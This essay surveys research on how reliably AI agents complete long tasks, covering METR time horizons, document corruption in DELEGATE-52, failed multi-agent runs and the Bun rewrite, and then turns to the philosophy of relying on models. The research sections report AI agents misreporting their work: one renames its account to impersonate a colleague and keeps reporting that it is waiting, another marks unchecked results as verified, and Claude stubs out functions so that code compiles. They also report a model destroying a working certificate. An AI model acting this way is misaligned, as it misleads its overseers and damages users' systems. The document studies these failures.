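Most work doesn't divide into countable steps the way a batch of invoices does. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds on 50% of attempts.

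To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. Each AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

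In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours.

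METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the particular project, as a freelancer would be, and the tasks had clear instructions and results that a program could check. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of what an experienced employee does in 12 hours. By a 1,000-hour task, METR means work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault, rather than a thousand separate one-hour problems.

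The figures are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few very long tasks, that METR had often estimated their length instead of timing people doing them, and that the newest models could already do nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) had already warned, when it enlarged the task set in January, that the set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In May it added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

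In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry showed how fragile the estimates are. When he changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now better. This happened because a single curve is fitted to both short and long tasks. Odd failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, so it stayed above 50% for longer. When Barry instead left out the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes.

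The trend seems more secure than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, some doublings may be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

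In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and stated in the title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. When models had to design new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

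Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that horizons on real work are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run and serve models.

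*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These lengths aren't directly comparable with METR's, because a specialist may need only a tenth of the time a capable newcomer does. The essay argues that this difference explains only part of the gap. Either way, a manager shouldn't read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can do in her office.

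### Whether the risk changes as a task goes on

METR's curve describes how success declines with length, but it doesn't explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one by working on it in two halves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation based on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

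P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same simple model of independent steps, with work measured in minutes of human time instead of invoices.

The constant rate gives a definite prediction for other success rates. The 80% horizon should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

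Ord also took the good fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but a constant failure rate alone doesn't show this. In the repair model, an agent that fixes ten out of eleven errors also has a nearly constant failure rate, only a much lower one. People's success rates did decline more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the figures might mix people of different abilities.

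In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate because of a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k, which we can write as

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stages is less likely to fail in the later ones. If k is above 1, the rate rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

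The table applies both versions to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

A falling error rate is good for very long tasks but bad for anyone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time. In OpenAI's figures for October, success also declines more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would predict. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% at two to four hours should become about 21% at four to eight hours, but the actual figure was 35%.

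The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve, because there is little data at that level. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve, although the two fit the available data about equally well. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a useful estimate by extrapolating from the 50% horizon.

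### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A mix of easy and hard tasks could also explain why success declines so slowly. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but half the tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The last row of the table shows the success rates we would expect if all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, chosen to match the average success rate at one hour.

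| Length of task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 93% | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Success on hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 72% | 56% | 41% | 29% |
| Expected with one constant rate | 72% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than a constant error rate predicts, because nearly all the successes at eight hours come from easy tasks. The agent never becomes safer as a task goes on, although the average makes it look that way.

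Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, under fairly general assumptions, a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task can produce the same curve, given the right mix of task difficulties. When Hamilton's method gives k = 0.6, we can conclude only that k within a task is at least 0.6, and it could be 1 or 2. So Hamilton's result does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

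There is good evidence that METR's tasks are such a mix. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

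Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, two one-hour attempts expose an agent to as much risk as one two-hour task. The chance that both attempts succeed should therefore equal the chance of succeeding once at twice the length, however many easy and hard tasks there are. The agent in the table has a 93% chance on each easy one-hour task and a 50% chance on each hard one. The chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is, on average,

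(0.93² + 0.50²) / 2 = 0.56

which is the average for a single attempt at two hours. The repeated attempts have revealed the constant rate that the average concealed.

More generally, Zhao's model implies that

P(two successes at length t) = P(one success at length 2^(1/k) × t)

If the rate falls within a task, k is below 1 and the equivalent single task is more than twice as long. If the rate rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long, because the later part of a long task is riskier than the start of a new one.

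Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. METR's older data pointed to a rising rate for five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, even when Zhao compared only attempts that METR had launched at different times. The newer data are less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for five leading models, and it pointed to a rising rate for three. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the evidence was not clear for any of the ten leading models.

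We would expect a rising rate if mistakes led to more mistakes. But Zhao's conclusion depends on assumptions we can't check with METR's data, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also assumes that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. The difficulty of a task for an agent might instead grow faster than the time a person needs, which would look the same in the data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut off at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues could do something similar because their task was a sum they could stop at any word.

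Whether an agent fails at random or on particular tasks may matter more to someone delegating work than how often it fails. If it enters one invoice in a hundred wrongly at random, she can run it twice and check the entries that differ. If it always misreads invoices from one supplier, both runs will contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

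## What happens when models are given long pieces of work

The agent that enters invoices is imaginary, and most of METR's tasks have results that a program can check. But in much of the work people delegate, someone hands over a document, asks for a change, and assumes that everything they didn't mention will stay the same.

### Documents that come back damaged

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested that assumption in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, music notation and crystallography. They collected about six real documents per domain and wrote five to ten edits that a user might want for each document.

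Judging such edits would normally require an expert to prepare the right answers. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with an instruction that undoes it. For example, in one session the model must split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. In another session, with no memory of the first, it must merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so a program can score the result by comparing it with the original.

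Each pair of edits is a round trip, and each test had ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The prompt also contained related documents that the edits didn't require, since people at work rarely supply only the relevant files. Each domain had its own scoring program. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

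The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models. The last column shows what each model would have scored if every round trip had lost the same share of the remaining score as the first one did.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | After 10 at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
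| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | under 0.1 |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. A short trial would have been a poor guide to the final result. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten.

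Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after ten round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain in which most models were ready (17 of the 19). The models couldn't run the code in the main test, so error messages can't explain their success with Python. Laban and colleagues connect that success with earlier findings that models do best in fields where developers can reward correct answers automatically during training.

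The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but got some of it wrong. An error such as a changed number is probably harder for a reader to notice than a missing page.

Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents from the prompt raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

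### Whether the damage speeds up

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure in the last column is

100 × 0.968^10 ≈ 72

A score of 96.8 is an average that could come from slight damage to every document or severe damage to a few. It is not the probability that a document came back intact, so this calculation differs from the similar-looking one for a batch of invoices.

Every model in the table did better than a constant rate of loss would predict. If damage made further damage more likely, we might expect them to do worse than that. But their better results don't show that the models became more careful as they went on.

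One possible explanation is that the test mixes easy and hard documents, as METR's data mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% of their remaining score on every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average is then 96.8 after one round trip and 81.4 after ten, close to Gemini's actual result. The researchers also reused the same edits once they had run through them all. An edit may do most of its harm the first time, since a detail can't be lost twice. That might be why GPT-5.4 kept losing content but more slowly when they extended the test to 100 interactions, finishing at 58.7.

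The losses within each run were uneven. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. Over ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. In other rounds the documents came back almost intact. Someone who stops checking after finding the first three edits perfect could therefore miss most of the damage.

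Earlier errors sometimes caused later ones. About 8% of the steps in the worst round trips were impossible to carry out because earlier errors had removed something the instruction referred to. So premise 4 is true of this kind of unattended work in the weaker sense that damage accumulates. The results give much less support to the stronger claim that each mistake makes the next more likely.

### Tools without a check, and other limits of the test

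In the main test, a model had to write out the whole document again after each edit. A person would use copy and paste, or search and replace, and leave the rest alone. The researchers therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by six points on average and by three for GPT-5.4.

The models still retyped files when they had the tools. Even GPT-5.4, which used code the most, wrote files out directly slightly more often than it edited them by running code. With the tools, the models also had to process two to five times as much text. A model could use the tools to compare its output with the original, but this basic set-up had no separate check that could reject a bad edit.

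After the results attracted attention, the researchers published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026). It describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure whether users get what they want. It adds that commercial systems can reduce such damage with verification and tools designed for particular fields, but gives no figures.

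A round trip also can't show which of its two edits went wrong, and it can make a model that does only part of what the user asked look better than it is. A model that moves only half the expenses into separate files, for example, has less to put back. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge a sample of the edits, and it classed about one in six as only partly carried out. The researchers did not measure how much people would damage the same documents.

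The leading models in the test date from early 2026, and newer ones have replaced them. GPT-5.4's final score was nearly five times that of a version of GPT-4o released 16 months earlier, so the 25% figure may already be out of date.

### Evidence that agents did not use

DELEGATE-52 measures damage but doesn't explain how agents cause it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for explanations in the records of failed runs. Their first example is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

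Their main study covers 95 other failed runs, from six systems in which several agents work together. For each run, they looked for the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

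In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong. The agents usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. An agent caught in a loop would typically choose a different next step but keep the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

This last result follows almost automatically from how the researchers chose their cases. They studied only failures, and in each one they recorded a mistake that had led to the failure. A mistake that the agents had fully repaired would not have been on the list. The agents did repair some mistakes. In 11 runs, human reviewers had blamed an earlier mistake than the one Wang and colleagues recorded, and in most of these the agents later fixed that earlier mistake. To find out how often agents ignore contrary evidence, we would need the same analysis of runs that succeeded.

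A separate copy of Claude read and annotated each run, and Wang and colleagues did not check how much people would agree with the annotations. Where human reviewers had already marked the decisive step, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The runs come from older systems that answered questions or wrote programs in isolated test environments.

Some of these failures came mostly from the systems around the agents. One part of the larger collection contains 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter cut off the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

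When work passes between agents, an error can go unnoticed in more places. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which 11 agents in six departments could use only their own department's tools. Many models could do the work of a single role, but they succeeded much less often when a task had to pass through several roles. An agent in such a company often can't look up what a colleague saw, so it has to rely on what the colleague passes on.

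### Correct work that agents undid

The agents in the failed runs kept mistaken beliefs despite the evidence, but agents can also give up correct ones. When Sokol and colleagues argued models out of the belief that the Earth is round, the models could only talk, so we couldn't tell what they would have done. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could act.

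They built 365 tasks in which an agent had correctly finished a piece of work or taken over correct work from an earlier session. The agent was then told, in a message or a file, that this work had caused a later problem. The agent's files supported the work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were somewhere it couldn't look, such as a supplier's system. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. They measured harm by running a fixed set of events on whatever the agent left behind and counting how many failed.

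In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a fault on a correctly installed security certificate, which a website needs to offer encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections. It removed the certificate anyway, which took the service offline. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to investigate.

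Of the 14 models, Claude Sonnet 5 harmed correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. The weakest models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change. In more than half of the runs where Claude Opus 5 did harm, it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct.

Average harm was only about one point lower when agents had built and verified the work in the same session than when they had inherited it, and they were less likely to resist the accusation by citing evidence. The surrounding software mattered more for some models. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in one coding program and 43.1% in another.

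Mao and colleagues then tested safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which had damaged work in 41.9% of runs without them. The rate fell to 13.2% when a written rule told the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it could check for itself. It fell to 10.8% when software blocked destructive commands if the agent seemed to be admitting fault without grounds or overlooking evidence.

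But every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that never changed finished work would have done no damage. In a real company, many complaints are correct, and the same safeguards might make an agent slow to fix a genuine fault. The experiment also didn't test people. A junior engineer might well remove a certificate if her manager told her it had broken the website, especially if nobody had told her she could refuse.

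### A rewrite with a million checks

The best counterexample to the sceptic's picture of long tasks is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. It was a much larger piece of work than any of these. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage the computer's memory by hand, and memory errors kept causing crashes. In Rust, the compiler, which turns written code into a program, rejects many such errors before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year.

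Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result he reports. But other people can use the new version. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found good evidence that it already ran on the new version of Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code. Two others saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to find out why it was wrong. A fourth made the corrections.

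None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list of jobs. They then used Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks of what the program does and work whichever language it is written in. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test had passed on every type of computer and after confirming that the tests had really run.

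If nobody had checked the draft, the work would have been a complete failure. The agents made thousands of errors, but the compiler and the tests exposed many of them and kept reporting each one until somebody fixed it. In terms of the simple repair model, the chance of repair was high enough to make up for a high rate of error. The documents in DELEGATE-52 had no such checks, and each error became part of the text that the next session started from.

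The checks could not catch everything, and Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days. When the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. The compiler accepts empty functions, so a person had to notice the substitution. Sumner usually handled such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. In this case, he gave the reviewers a new rule to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

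Even so, 19 new faults got past the tests. One came from a line that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust leaves checks of that type out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added there, although everything worked in the version that developers used for testing. Another fault came from a temporary value that Claude had marked for replacement but left in place.

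In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the engineering newsletter writer Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat the rewrite: an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A lawyer drafting a new kind of contract has no earlier version to check it against. We also can't infer from one success how often such projects fail, since people are less likely to write about the ones they abandon.

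### Missing knowledge and missing checks

Agents may fail at long tasks mainly because they don't know enough, as a sceptic about their knowledge would expect. But if they fail because nothing catches their mistakes, even an agent that knew a great deal could ruin a document.

Some of the damage in DELEGATE-52 probably comes from ignorance. Models did worse on textile patterns than on Python, and they may know less about how people write them down. But ignorance can hardly explain why GPT-5.4 did so much worse on long documents than on short ones. Someone who can reorganise a one-page ledger correctly understands ledgers, so if she makes mistakes in a ten-page one, she has probably lost her place.

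The failed runs support the same conclusion. In 42% of them, the first mistake was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in another 11% an agent misread or dropped something it had received. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as placeholder text where a tool needed a real access key or file location. Those cases involve both kinds of failure, because the agent lacked a fact but could have noticed this and looked for it. Wang and colleagues expect that human reviewers would change some of these labels, so the percentages are approximate.

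Mao and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence. None of the agents could find out whether the accusation was true, so the ones that kept the certificate knew no more about the fault than the one that removed it. The written rule prevented more than two thirds of the damage, even though it contained no information about the fault. These agents mostly had what they needed to act well but did not use it.

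Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards could have caught the mistakes in their failed runs. They judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of them. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the rest, the fault was usually already in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. These judgments come from reading the records, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

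However, writing a good check also takes knowledge. Bun's tests record what people had learned over several years about how the program should behave. Claude could do without some of that knowledge because it could find its mistakes by running the tests. A sceptic could fairly say that the rewrite succeeded because people who understood Bun had already done much of the thinking.

Such checks are harder to supply for other work. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts that accepts an edit only if it stays within a small part of the text, the document still compiles, and its numbers match the recorded evidence. The evaluation used only 24 short manuscripts, with one model proposing the edits. The paper suggests using the same method for contracts, with a program that checks each changed clause for compliance, but someone who understands the client's business would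 have to judge whether the clause still protects the client.

A much simpler check is useful for the Hack Club ledger. After a model splits the ledger into separate files, the files together should have the same number of entries and the same total amount as the original. Comparing these figures would expose most dropped payments and altered amounts, whether or not the model understands accounting. It wouldn't expose a payment filed under the wrong type of expense, so someone who knows what the money was for would still have to review the files.

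## Whether it is reasonable to rely on a system that may not know

The ledger check, which works whether or not the model understands accounting, is awkward for the last step of the sceptical argument. A sceptic who concludes that people should not give models responsibility because models know nothing is relying on a further premise:

One should not rely on what does not know.

### Relying on things that know nothing

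It can be reasonable to rely on something that knows nothing. A nurse relies on a thermometer to decide whether a child has a fever, and an engineer relies on a calculator to work out whether a beam will hold up a roof. Knowledge isn't enough to make reliance reasonable either, since a surgeon may know exactly how to remove an appendix and be too drunk to do it.

We can rely on a textbook, though it knows nothing, because its authors knew the subject. This suggests revising the premise to say that one should rely on something only if it knows or somebody who knows stands behind it. Thermometers and calculators meet this condition, because the people who designed them understood how they work. Language models seem not to. Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce particular outputs, or why some do so well on new data. Duede argues that we consider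 instruments and experts reliable for different sorts of reasons, and that our reasons for believing in deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) don't reduce to either.

Even this version is too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They had good evidence from a great many patients that it worked.

### Reliance, testimony and trust

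Suppose a small importer uses a model to choose the customs code for each shipment. The code determines the duty, and a wrong one costs the firm 10,000 euros on average. If the manager treats the model as an instrument, she only needs evidence that its codes are usually right.

The manager might instead take the model's word for it, as she would a colleague's. Philosophers call this accepting testimony, and they disagree about when someone's word is enough by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), reductionists hold that a hearer's reasons for believing testimony must come from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony can itself be a reason for belief, but their view is hard to extend to models. Reynolds argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of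 human testimony but not the standing of a witness, because no speaker takes responsibility for what the model writes. The manager therefore needs evidence about the model's record on either view.

A user may still be able to learn from a system that doesn't know what it tells her. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who takes Genesis literally but keeps her faith out of the classroom, and so teaches her pupils the Earth's real age. They learn it from someone who doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on whether her words are reliable, not whether her beliefs are. In *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, Zimmerman (2008) accepts the example but not the conclusion. Zimmerman argues that liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like the teacher, so listeners have good reason to care what a speaker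 believes.

That reservation is weaker for models. We care about a speaker's beliefs partly because we can rarely test many of her statements. The manager can compare hundreds of the model's codes with the correct ones, which is much easier than finding out what the model believes.

Trust requires more than reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trusting people requires being open to betrayal by them and relying on them to be competent and willing. Annette Baier, whom the entry cites, observed that we are disappointed but not betrayed when something we merely relied on fails. A manager who checks every code relies on the model without trusting it.

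It would be reasonable to use a model as the nurse uses her thermometer even if a sceptic is right that nobody should trust one in this sense. Delegation is closer to trust, because the person who delegates stops checking each step. An agent can also go wrong in ways that a thermometer can't. The agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question was able to send messages, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Whether or not an agent can be willing to do anything, its employer needs evidence that it will do what she asked even when it could do something easier.

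### Acting only on what one knows

Some philosophers think that acting well requires knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* (2008) argues that one should treat p as a reason for acting only if one knows that p. Suppose someone holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize, and a stranger offers her a cent for it. She reasons that the ticket will lose and that a cent is better than nothing, so she sells. This is absurd, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose. Hawthorne and Stanley's explanation is that she doesn't know it will. Similarly, a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if it turns out to be safe.

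This principle concerns the knowledge of the person who acts, so it doesn't give the sceptic the premise he needs. When the nurse treats the fever, she satisfies the principle because she knows the child's temperature, even though she learned it from a device that knows nothing. The manager can satisfy it too, if the model enables her to know which code is right.

Perhaps it doesn't. If the model gets two codes in 100 wrong and the manager has nothing else to go on, she has less reason to think that a particular code is right than the ticket holder has to think that her ticket will lose. But Schwarz objects to the principle because people constantly have to act without knowing which option is best, by weighing chances and consequences. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that one can act on knowledge of the chances. If a driver asks five people the way to a restaurant and three point left, she doesn't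 know that the restaurant is on the left, but she knows what they told her, and that is a good enough reason to turn left. Similarly, the manager can know that the model got 490 of its last 500 codes right, and plan for the occasional mistake.

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that action sometimes requires less than knowledge and sometimes more. In one example, a woman checks a railway timetable online and leaves her office in time for the 12.20 train. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but that one also lists a 12.20. She doesn't know about the train, because her belief is true only by luck, yet it seems fine for her to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley, who hold that people should act only on what they know, treat such cases as excusable breaches of that principle, whereas Brown thinks the woman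 does nothing that needs excusing.

In Brown's other main example, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, but she should still check the notes before she operates. It can be unreasonable to rely on what one knows even when little is at stake. Someone who knows she was born in England would be foolish to accept a bet that pays a tiny fraction of a penny if she is right and costs her £3 if she is wrong. This counts against the objection that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney is diseased because so much is at stake.

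Brown's examples seem convincing, and the surgeon's case matters for both sides of the dispute about AI. Even if a model knows the right customs code, the manager may still need to check it.

People in some roles also owe others more than a correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes another of Lackey's examples, in which a doctor learns from a colleague, just before an appointment, that her patient has pancreatic cancer. She knows the diagnosis but nothing else about the test results. Lackey thinks she shouldn't tell the patient yet, because he is entitled to an expert who has examined the evidence. A doctor who passes on a model's correct diagnosis without looking at the scan is in much the same position.

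### When a belief based on a model's output is justified

AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high proportion are very accurate. Beisbart thinks we are therefore justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. Durán (2025) develops a similar idea into a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that an algorithm's reliability can justify its outputs even if nobody can see how it reached them.

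Durán gives the example of a team that used an AI system to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Clinical trials later showed that the drug reduced deaths. The system's output could justify testing the drug long before anything justified its routine use in patients, so the strength of evidence needed depends on how someone plans to use it.

This sort of justification should satisfy even someone who, like Hila, thinks that knowing something requires access to reasons, because a user who has tested a model has reasons to believe its answers even if the model has no access to reasons itself.

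A useful track record has to be longer than people might expect. If a model's true error rate were 2%, its chance of getting n codes in a row right would be 0.98^n, which first falls below 5% at 149 codes. The manager therefore needs about 150 correct codes in a row before she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. For an error rate below 0.1%, she needs nearly 3,000. The record also applies only to one model with one set of instructions, so the manager has to repeat at least some of the testing when the developer replaces the model.

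The new case must also resemble the old ones. A thousand correct codes for cotton shirts are weak evidence that a model will code a shipment of lithium batteries correctly. Similarity is hard to judge, since a model may treat two cases very differently even when they look alike to a person, as GPT-4 did with balls and spheres. A cautious manager would test the model separately on each type of goods.

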